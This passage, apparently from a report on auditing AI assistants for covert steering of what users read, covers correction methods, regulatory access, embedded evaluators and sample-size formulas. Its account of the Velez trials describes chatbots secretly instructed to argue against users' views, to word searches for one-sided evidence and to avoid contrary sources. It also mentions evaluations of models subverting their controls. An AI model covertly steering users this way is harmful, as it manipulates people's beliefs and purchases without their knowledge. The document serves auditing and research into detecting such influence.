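The main test used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies in their pools. A study's score depended on whether it reported a rise or a fall in the outcome, not on whether the treatment helped patients. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each ran a four-round search on every question under three orderings (original, supporting studies first and opposing studies first), for a total of 1,200 searches.

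The other test used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debatable claims. Xiao and colleagues replaced its search tool with a fixed collection of documents so they could record every document's selection probability. They ran 216 searches and based the main analysis on the first two documents selected in each.

In the table, error is the estimate's average distance from the true pool average. Sensitivity is how far the estimate moves when the supporting documents come first instead of the opposing ones. Lower values are better for both.

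| Method | Medical questions: error | Medical questions: sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Correction with shrinkage | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, the correction with shrinkage reduced error by 9.2% and sensitivity by 39.4% compared with the plain average. But the full correction, the only version the proof covers, did worse than no correction on both measures. With four documents per search, the noise the weights added outweighed the bias they removed.

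The improvements on the public agent were much larger, at 60.1% for error and 87.2% for sensitivity. However, prediction alone achieved about 97% of the error reduction without using anything the agent had read, so the selection probabilities contributed little to accuracy in this test.

In another test, on 36 debatable claims with up to ten rounds of search, the correction with shrinkage had an error of 0.310. Giving every claim the average score from an earlier set of claims produced a lower error, 0.279.

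Shrinkage makes any estimate steadier, so Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler form of shrinkage in 28 settings. When both methods had the same error, their method was less sensitive to order in ten settings and more sensitive in none. It was more accurate in three settings and less accurate in ten when both were equally sensitive. An auditor who already has good predictions for the whole pool may gain some stability from using the selection probabilities, but perhaps no accuracy.

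### Why correction can't measure the effect of a policy

A successful correction also removes the effect that an auditor of steering is looking for. Suppose an agent searches an evenly split pool twice. The documents it opens average 0.5 when favourable documents are ranked first and −0.5 when unfavourable ones are, so the ranking has moved the average by a full point. If the auditor corrects both averages, they become 0 and the difference disappears.

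Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method recovers the same pool average under every selection policy, its estimates for any two policies are the same on average, however differently those policies treated the reader. To measure a policy's effect, the auditor has to run it and a second policy and compare their uncorrected averages.

For a single policy, the auditor can compare the uncorrected average with the corrected one over many searches, as in the first example. The difference measures the total tilt, but it doesn't show how much comes from choosing documents and how much from deciding when to stop.

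Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches to separate the effect of choosing documents from the effect of deciding when to stop. Either the agent chose the documents or the software drew them at random, and either the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times on each of 200 medical questions with each of two models. Agents that could stop did so after about five rounds on average.

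For example, the opened documents might have these average scores:

| | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of documents | 0 | 0.05 |
| Agent chooses documents | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When the agent controls only selection, it adds 0.20, and when it controls only stopping, it adds 0.05. When it controls both, it adds 0.30, which is 0.05 more than the two separate effects combined.

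In the real experiment, the effect of selection was fairly consistent from run to run. On a scale where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly on how strongly each question is affected, selection scored 0.68 for both models, while stopping scored only about 0.10. Three runs can therefore give a rough idea of which questions an agent's choice of documents skews, but almost no information about which questions its stopping skews.

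The results also fit the theorem. Differences between corrected estimates correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27 with the selection effects measured directly in the experiment. When the researchers held the later queries fixed, the correlation was close to zero.

### Probabilities that ordinary logs leave out

Xiao and colleagues knew the selection probabilities because their own software made the final choices. In the ten-round test, for example, the model only recommended whether to stop, and the software then stopped with a probability of 75% or 10%, depending on the recommendation. A commercial assistant may have no such step. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not the reasoning that leads from evidence to conclusions. Rerunning the same steps doesn't recover that reasoning,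 since the model may choose differently.

Reruns can still help an auditor estimate the probabilities. If the company saved the state of a search, the auditor could restart the model from that point 1,000 times and count how often it opens each study. A study that it never opens could have any chance from zero to about 0.3%. In a pool of 20, the auditor can't tell whether such a study has no chance of being opened or needs a weight of at least 17.

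Estimated probabilities worked as well as exact ones in one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations. But the method kept only 5% of the correction in that simulation, so even large errors in the probabilities would have had little effect.

To weight against the full pool, the auditor also needs the search engine's records, which may belong to another company.

### The Commission's use of Google's search data

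A regulator can demand records that a company would not volunteer. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service an illegal advantage in search results. According to the Commission's announcement, its evidence included 5.2 terabytes of Google search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, along with internal documents, traffic data and experiments on how people click.

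In the search results, Google placed its own service at or near the top, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. Click data from desktop computers showed that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, and the top result on the second page received about 1%. Relevance alone couldn't explain this gap, because moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

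Google's algorithms could push rival comparison services down the page, but Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. The reference policy was therefore equal treatment under Google's own rules, so the Commission did not have to decide which service deserved to come first. An auditor could apply the same standard to an assistant whose owner also sells products. However, the assistant's preference may come from training, in which case there is no separate rule to find.

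Cases like this are slow. The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024.

### Researchers' access under EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers independent researchers a way to get such data. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require these services to provide data and explain how their algorithms work. Researchers can request non-public data once a national regulator has vetted them, but only to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Skewed answers to health questions from millions of people might count as such a risk, but one hospital's purchase would not.

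The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Under them, researchers may request, for example, data on recommendations and the results of experiments on users. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or handing them over would expose trade secrets. So an assistant's operator could reply that it never recorded selection probabilities.

The Act covers some assistants because they are part of a designated service, such as X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into X's use of Grok. A standalone assistant needs its own designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission was then assessing whether to designate it. Researchers have no right to a service's data until it is designated,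 however many users it has, and its duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies it of the designation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) gives the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly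 whether it considers a redaction justified.

An audit of real searches would use customer data, so under these terms METR could probably publish overall figures for tilt but not the conversations behind them.

Other agreements allow more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

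A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy the same day, in a reply with the same title. A company could likewise withhold the full report of an audit of search records if the evidence revealed how its retrieval system works.

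OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

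Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closer to the subject of covert influence, because Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and examine selected tests and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models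 that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The listed materials do not include users' conversations, so Transluce could not use them to measure tilt in real searches. But it may run some of its own tests on the models. For example, it could repeat the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues and read the model's unedited reasoning as it chooses between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one.

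## Field trials that measure users' decisions

An auditor may establish that 70% of the studies an assistant shows hospital buyers favour device A, when a fair draw would show 50%, and still not know whether any hospital bought the device because of it. Some buyers distrust the assistant, some read further, and some have made up their minds before they ask. The earlier figures for how tilt changes belief assume a reader who follows Bayes' rule, and most participants in the laboratory experiments on ranking had little at stake.

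A randomised field trial directly tests whether altering what an assistant retrieves changes users' decisions. Researchers randomly assign users to the normal system or an altered one and let them use it in their daily lives. They then measure something outside the system, such as survey answers, votes or purchase orders. Clicks are a poor substitute, because a buyer who opens a manufacturer's page may still order a competitor's device. The groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes from the alteration or from chance.

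The comparison has to include everyone in the altered group, even people who never encountered the altered content. People who encounter it have usually asked about the subject, so they differ from the average user in the other group.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large trials of this kind during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party had not changed significantly.

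Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but demoted content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, such content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what they saw. None of eight preregistered measures of attitude changed detectably, although an auditor who looked only at the feeds would have reported a large change.

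Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect and could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, but the study could have missed some effects as small as those in the later trials.

### Reordering feeds without the company

Researchers can also run a trial without the platform's help. A browser extension can read a feed as it loads, move or rewrite posts and insert survey questions, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024).

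A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, some saw fewer flagged posts, some saw more, and the rest kept their normal feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with the normal-feed group, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06.

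About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from the feeds. But moving flagged posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, which for most readers was close to removal.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 users. The rankings favoured constructive posts, added news from reliable outlets or brought in content likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100.

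The trial also had trouble keeping participants for six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which would have biased the comparison. The extension could not alter phone apps, where most social media use takes place, so a platform that changed its own ranking might produce a larger effect.

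An extension is less useful for testing retrieval. It could reorder the links under an assistant's answer, but by then the assistant has read its sources and written the text. To change what the assistant reads, researchers need the operator's cooperation or an assistant of their own.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

Removing a suspected influence may not undo it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2023 with 4,965 American users. X already offered both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers only had to pay users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks.

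Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the algorithm off made no measurable difference to people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. But the users who started on each feed had chosen it themselves, so the two groups may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

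The Facebook and Instagram trials may have missed the algorithm's earlier effects because they altered the feeds of people who had been using it for years. A trial that removed a sponsor from an assistant could miss the sponsor's earlier effects in the same way. A buyer who has already shortlisted device A may keep it on the list after the assistant becomes neutral, and an assistant with memory may keep drawing on the old conversations. Testing new users would reduce this problem.

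### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search for the trial reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before the researchers assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

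For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this whenever the conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without the instruction, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

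Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. Covert persuasion shifted 1% of votes on it, and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 1% could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6% to 3.7%, so the trial does not show that covert persuasion would have changed any votes.

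This chatbot argued for a position rather than only selecting documents, so 0.034 does not estimate the effect of steering through retrieval. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. This would be much less of a problem for a sponsor of device A, because a buyer who asks which device to buy has already raised the subject.

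The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains the low estimate. Adjusting for people the chatbot never tried to persuade raises it only to 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change any more. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

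The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This group was not random, but the figure suggests that some of the covert effect fades. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so the trial doesn't show how long the 0.36 effect lasted.

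A pilot on the same platform came closer to steering through retrieval. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers randomly split 4,423 participants between two versions of the chatbot. They instructed one version to argue that social media benefits mental health when the topic came up, and the other to give a balanced account. They also instructed the one-sided version to word its search queries to find evidence of benefits, cite supportive sources and avoid seeking contrary ones. Participants were paid to discuss social media, so nearly everyone had reason to raise it.

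Attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the difference was no longer significant. The instruction combined slanted searches with open-ended argument, so the result doesn't show what the searches contributed. None of the trials described here had the four groups needed to separate the two effects: slanted searches alone, argument alone, both and neither.

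Participants exposed to the covert persuasion were slightly more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to recommend it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect such a campaign because it has to appear in the chatbot's words. Steering through retrieval leaves an auditor less evidence, since each answer may be accurate and neutral in tone.

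### How many people a trial needs

The required sample follows from the size of the effect. If researchers measure attitudes in standard deviations, the difference between two groups of n people has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n). A test with a 5% false positive rate reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of trials to pass that mark, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives:

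n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.034 takes about 13,600 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.36 takes about 120, because an effect one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many people.

Measuring attitudes beforehand cuts these numbers, because most of the variation in the final answers was there before the trial. People who liked basic income in August mostly still liked it in September. If r is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers, the earlier ones predict a share r² of the variation, and the researchers can subtract that part:

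n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

| Effect | Size (standard deviations) | No earlier measurement | r² = 0.5 | r² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, Velez and colleagues | 0.36 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| X's algorithm switched on, Gauthier and colleagues | 0.12 | 1,100 | 550 | 220 |
| Covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues | 0.034 | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,700 |
| Five feed rankings, Stray and colleagues | 0.027 | 21,500 | 10,800 | 4,300 |

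The correlation has to be high to reduce the trial's size much. The trial needs 25% fewer people when r is 0.5, because r² is 0.25, and 81% fewer when r is 0.9.

Velez and colleagues had measured each person's view of basic income six times before the final survey, in which they compared 1,154 people with 1,412. Without adjustment, groups of that size would give a standard error of about 0.040, but they report 0.018. The earlier answers and other background data must therefore have accounted for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the variation, making the comparison as precise as an unadjusted one with four or five times as many people.

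Even so, the trial was small for the effect it found. The researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which needs a difference of only 1.645 standard errors. If the true effect was 0.034, this test had about 60% power, and the usual two-sided test would have had about 47%. Any estimate below 0.030 would have counted as no effect. When a trial this size finds a small effect, it will therefore tend to overstate it.

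Few hospitals buy the same device every month, so a hospital's purchase has no earlier measurement of the same kind to compare it with. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of buyers who choose device A would take about 39,000 buyers per group. Detecting the effect of the 2-point tilt described earlier, which raised that share from 50% to almost 54%, would take about 2,900 per group.

### Effects that cancel in the average

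Velez and colleagues could find a small effect partly because they knew which way the chatbot was pushing each person. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. The researchers counted both shifts as movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. If they had compared average support for basic income instead, the two shifts would have nearly cancelled, leaving a difference of about 0.007 standard deviations. Without earlier measurements, detecting that difference would take more than 300,000 people per group.

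An assistant with several sponsors could produce the same pattern by steering private hospitals towards device A and public ones towards device B. An auditor who suspects this split in advance can reverse the sign of the effect for one group, as the researchers did, so that the two effects don't cancel. The test then needs no more people than it would for a uniform effect of the same size.

Without such a suspicion, the auditor can search for subgroups where the effect differs, but about one test in 20 will give a false alarm. Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 preregistered subgroup tests, so they could expect about 14 false alarms. After correcting for this, they found no significant effects. In the X trial, the views of Republicans and independents seemed to shift while Democrats' views changed little, but Gauthier and colleagues say the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

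Opposite shifts also spread people's answers out, but an auditor who compared the spread in the two groups would have no realistic chance of detecting small effects. If half the users moved 0.034 up and half 0.034 down, regardless of their earlier views, the variance would rise by about 0.1%. Detecting that would take more than 20 million people per group.

### Effects on a few decisions

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 3.4% of people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. The difference matters a lot if those few people are about to sign a contract.

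In the earlier example, an assistant that picked favourable studies 60% of the time raised purchases of device A from 50% to 68%. A trial with about 110 buyers per group would be enough to detect this. But if only one user in 100 is choosing such a device, purchases among all users rise from 0.50% to 0.68%, and the trial needs about 28,000 users per group. If the auditor can identify the buyers, about 11,000 users per group are enough, because they will include about 110 buyers.

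The auditor must identify the buyers using information from before the trial, such as a survey of planned purchases. If the altered assistant persuades more people to consider a new device, the buyers in the two groups will no longer be comparable. The figure of 0.099 for recent openings has this weakness because it depends on what people discussed during the trial.

A trial can also miss the effect by asking about the wrong decision. If an assistant promotes a different sponsor's product in each conversation, an auditor who asks about device A will not detect it. The auditor could instead ask what each person last bought with the assistant's help, then count how many of those purchases were sponsored products.

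### Consent and harm

People who know about a steering trial may be harder to steer. Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, and acknowledged that this may have weakened the effect. Consent forms can leave out the topic and direction of the steering, but people who agree to take part may still differ from those who refuse.

Researchers also avoid harming participants, which limits what they can learn. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect. They also planned to stop the trial before the election if it affected participants' welfare far more than expected. Piccardi and colleagues did increase exposure to hostile posts, but only for a week, and participants reported more anger and sadness while reading their feeds.

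Steering a hospital towards a worse device would be much harder to justify, since the harm would fall on patients who hadn't agreed to it. An auditor could limit the trial to devices that independent experts consider equally good and choose at random which one the assistant favours. If an assistant already favours a sponsor, the auditor could ask the operator to remove that bias for a random half of new users, so that nobody gets worse advice than before.

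## How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who measures only which documents an assistant shows needs far fewer observations than a field trial that measures people's decisions. Those decisions vary for many reasons unrelated to the assistant, while the auditor can observe directly which documents it selects. The number of documents needed depends mainly on how small a bias the auditor wants to detect.

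### The formula for one assistant

Let p₀ be the share of favourable documents under the reference policy, p₁ the assistant's own share and t the tilt, p₁ − p₀. To detect the tilt with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the auditor needs this many independent documents:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / t²

The first term allows for chance variation when the assistant follows the reference policy, and the second for chance variation when it doesn't. With an evenly split pool and an assistant that picks favourable studies 60% of the time, n is (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194. At 52%, n is about 4,900. For an even pool, n is roughly 2/t².

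The table lists these numbers next to each tilt's effect on hospital buyers who read five studies and buy device A if their belief exceeds 50%.

| Tilt | Buyers who choose A | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 84% | 47 |
| 10 points | 68% | 194 |
| 5 points | 59% | 783 |
| 2 points | 54% | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 52% | 19,600 |

A tilt of 2 points produces about a fifth as many extra buyers as a tilt of 10 points, but detecting it takes 25 times as many documents. Influence is roughly proportional to the size of the tilt, while the sample needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of that size.

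A single buyer has no chance of noticing. Even five favourable studies out of five fail a two-sided test, because five studies drawn at random from a large, evenly split pool all fall on the same side 6.25% of the time. The buyer would have to ask 39 times to collect 194 documents.

An auditor who already suspects the maker of device A can test only for a tilt toward device A, which lowers the number of documents needed from 194 to about 153. An audit also needs fewer documents when the reference share is closer to 0% or 100%, because such shares vary less by chance. For example, detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 108 documents.

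### Comparing two versions

If the auditor compares an assistant with and without a sponsor, both shares are uncertain. Each version then needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / t²

The number 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before those two values are rounded. For shares of 50% and 60%, n is about 385 documents from each version, or about 770 in total, which is four times as many as a comparison with a known pool needs.

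*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a planning calculation in which telling a rate of 50% from one of 57% takes 796 answers per condition. The formula here gives 794. The paper treats its figure as approximate because the calculation assumes independent answers, but the study asked the same questions repeatedly.

### Documents that resemble one another

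The five studies in an answer often come from the same query. If that query contains the word "benefits", all five are more likely to be favourable, so together they tell the auditor less than five separate draws would. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this. With m documents per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

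With five documents per answer and a within-answer correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the auditor needs 349 documents instead of 194, or 70 answers instead of 39. Comparing two versions takes 693 documents, or 139 answers, from each.

Weighting documents by exposure also reduces the information each answer provides. With the hospital buyers' exposures, five independent documents carry as much information as 3.8 equally weighted ones. An auditor who scores only the first document gets one observation per answer and needs 194 answers.

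The same correlation can help when comparing two versions. Suppose it arises because some topics attract more favourable studies than others, and this affects both versions equally. If the auditor asks both versions the same questions, the differences between topics cancel, and the number of documents needed from each version falls from 693 to about 308.

### More repeats or more topics

Asking one question 200 times is easier than writing 200 questions, but it answers a narrower one. It shows precisely how the assistant treats device A and almost nothing about how it treats the sponsor's other products. If the auditor asks about N topics R times each, the variance of the average is:

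Variance = (variance between topics + variance between repeats / R) / N

More repeats reduce only the second part. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.2 comes from the topic, so the assistant's true share of favourable documents varies between topics with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The table shows four ways to allocate 200 answers of five documents each.

| Topics | Answers per topic | Standard error of the average | Minimum detectable tilt |
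|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 points | None |
| 10 | 20 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.8 points | 11 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points | 6 points |

With one topic, the tilt would have to exceed 50 points, which is impossible when the reference is 50%.

To measure how much repeated runs can add, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result all five times, pass or fail, on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so five runs carried about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

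The correlation is probably lower for web searches than for code. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that when the same query was repeated, the websites cited in different runs had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Repeating a query therefore retrieves some new documents, but new documents about device A provide no information about device B.

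The best design depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Zhou and colleagues show that when an analyst ignores this distinction and treats all 495 runs of a model on 99 problems as independent, the margin of error is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for those 99.

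Results can vary widely between questions that look similar. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for users in Germany and in the United States. Differences between individual questions explained about two-thirds of the variation in answer stability, while subject area, assistant and country together explained less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, so an auditor who pilots with invented questions may underestimate the noise.

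The number of repeats also depends on what the auditor measures. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues then tested how many runs it takes to identify the item an assistant most often names first. Eight runs were nearly always enough when that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough about half the time and 25 runs about 60% of the time. An auditor who wants to know which device an assistant usually puts first may therefore need many more runs than one who wants to know which devices it mentions.

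### Five runs are too few

Many audits of chatbots use about five runs per condition. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) calculated what an audit of this size can detect when it compares one model's answers to one question under two conditions. For example, an auditor might ask for gift ideas for a husband and for a wife, and count the brands in each answer. The effect size is the chance that an answer from one condition names more brands than an answer from the other, minus the chance that it names fewer.

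| Effect | Power with 5 runs per condition | Power with 10 runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.08 | More than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 0.05–0.10 | 0.22–0.32 | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 0.15–0.19 | 0.43–0.63 | 15–25 |

The power figures are for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, and the last column also covers a second test. With five runs, the auditor would miss a large effect more than 80% of the time. With three runs per condition, the Mann–Whitney result can never be significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would separate the two groups perfectly 10% of the time.

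These simulated figures agree with the formula for field trials. For normally distributed data, a large effect on this scale is about 0.9 standard deviations, so the formula gives 15.7 / 0.9², or about 19 runs per condition. Żatuchin also drew small samples from another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered the same political questions 100 times. In those samples, the median power for large effects was 0.43 with five runs and 0.80 with ten. Power was probably higher than in the simulations because this group included effects well above 0.474.

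Five runs can still be enough for a different purpose. In a set of 250 questions put to three models, 84% of the variation in brand counts lay between combinations of model and question, so one or two runs were enough to tell which combinations produced more brands. Żatuchin recommends a pilot of about ten runs, followed by this rule for a reliability of 0.8:

Runs per topic = 4 × variance between repeats / variance between topics

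In the hospital example, the two variances are 0.04 and 0.05, which gives 3.2 answers per topic, so four would rank the topics fairly well by tilt. Testing whether one particular topic is tilted takes many more answers.

The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the results behind them came from synthetic data. He is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, whose product uses the method. The new power figures rest on stated assumptions that anyone can check.

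Sample-size formulas become unreliable when the sample is small. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested a formula of the same type on audits that look for test questions in a model's training data. It gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks. Simulating the exact test in advance fixed the problem, but gave somewhat larger samples than necessary. They also argue that a finding of "no evidence" means little unless the auditor states the test's power.

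### Drift

A larger sample doesn't help if the assistant changes during the audit. Suppose an auditor tests the version with a sponsor in September and the version without one in November. The sponsor has no influence, but between the tests a change in the search index lowers the share of favourable studies by 5 points. With 385 documents from each version, the auditor will report a difference 28% of the time instead of 5%. With 3,850 from each, this rises to 99%, because a larger sample makes the change in the index easier to detect.

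The pages an AI assistant cites normally change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days and compared how often each cited different pages of the same website. Within two weeks, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share that persisted was 14% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and zero for Perplexity.

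Over a few days, random variation in an assistant's answers matters more than drift. *Don't Measure Once* found that answers to the same question within 24 hours had an average source overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, about the same as answers from different days. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected all their answers in four days and found that the similarity of two answers didn't depend on the time between them.

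Alternating requests between the two versions remedies this, as it does with paired accounts. An auditor who compares answers with a candidate pool should also collect the pool over the same days as the answers. If last month's answers are compared with this month's web, a change in what was available may look like a tilt.

### Testing many topics at once

An auditor who doesn't know which products have sponsors might test 1,000 topics separately. With a 5% false positive rate, an honest assistant would trigger about 50 false alarms. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 topics below 5%.

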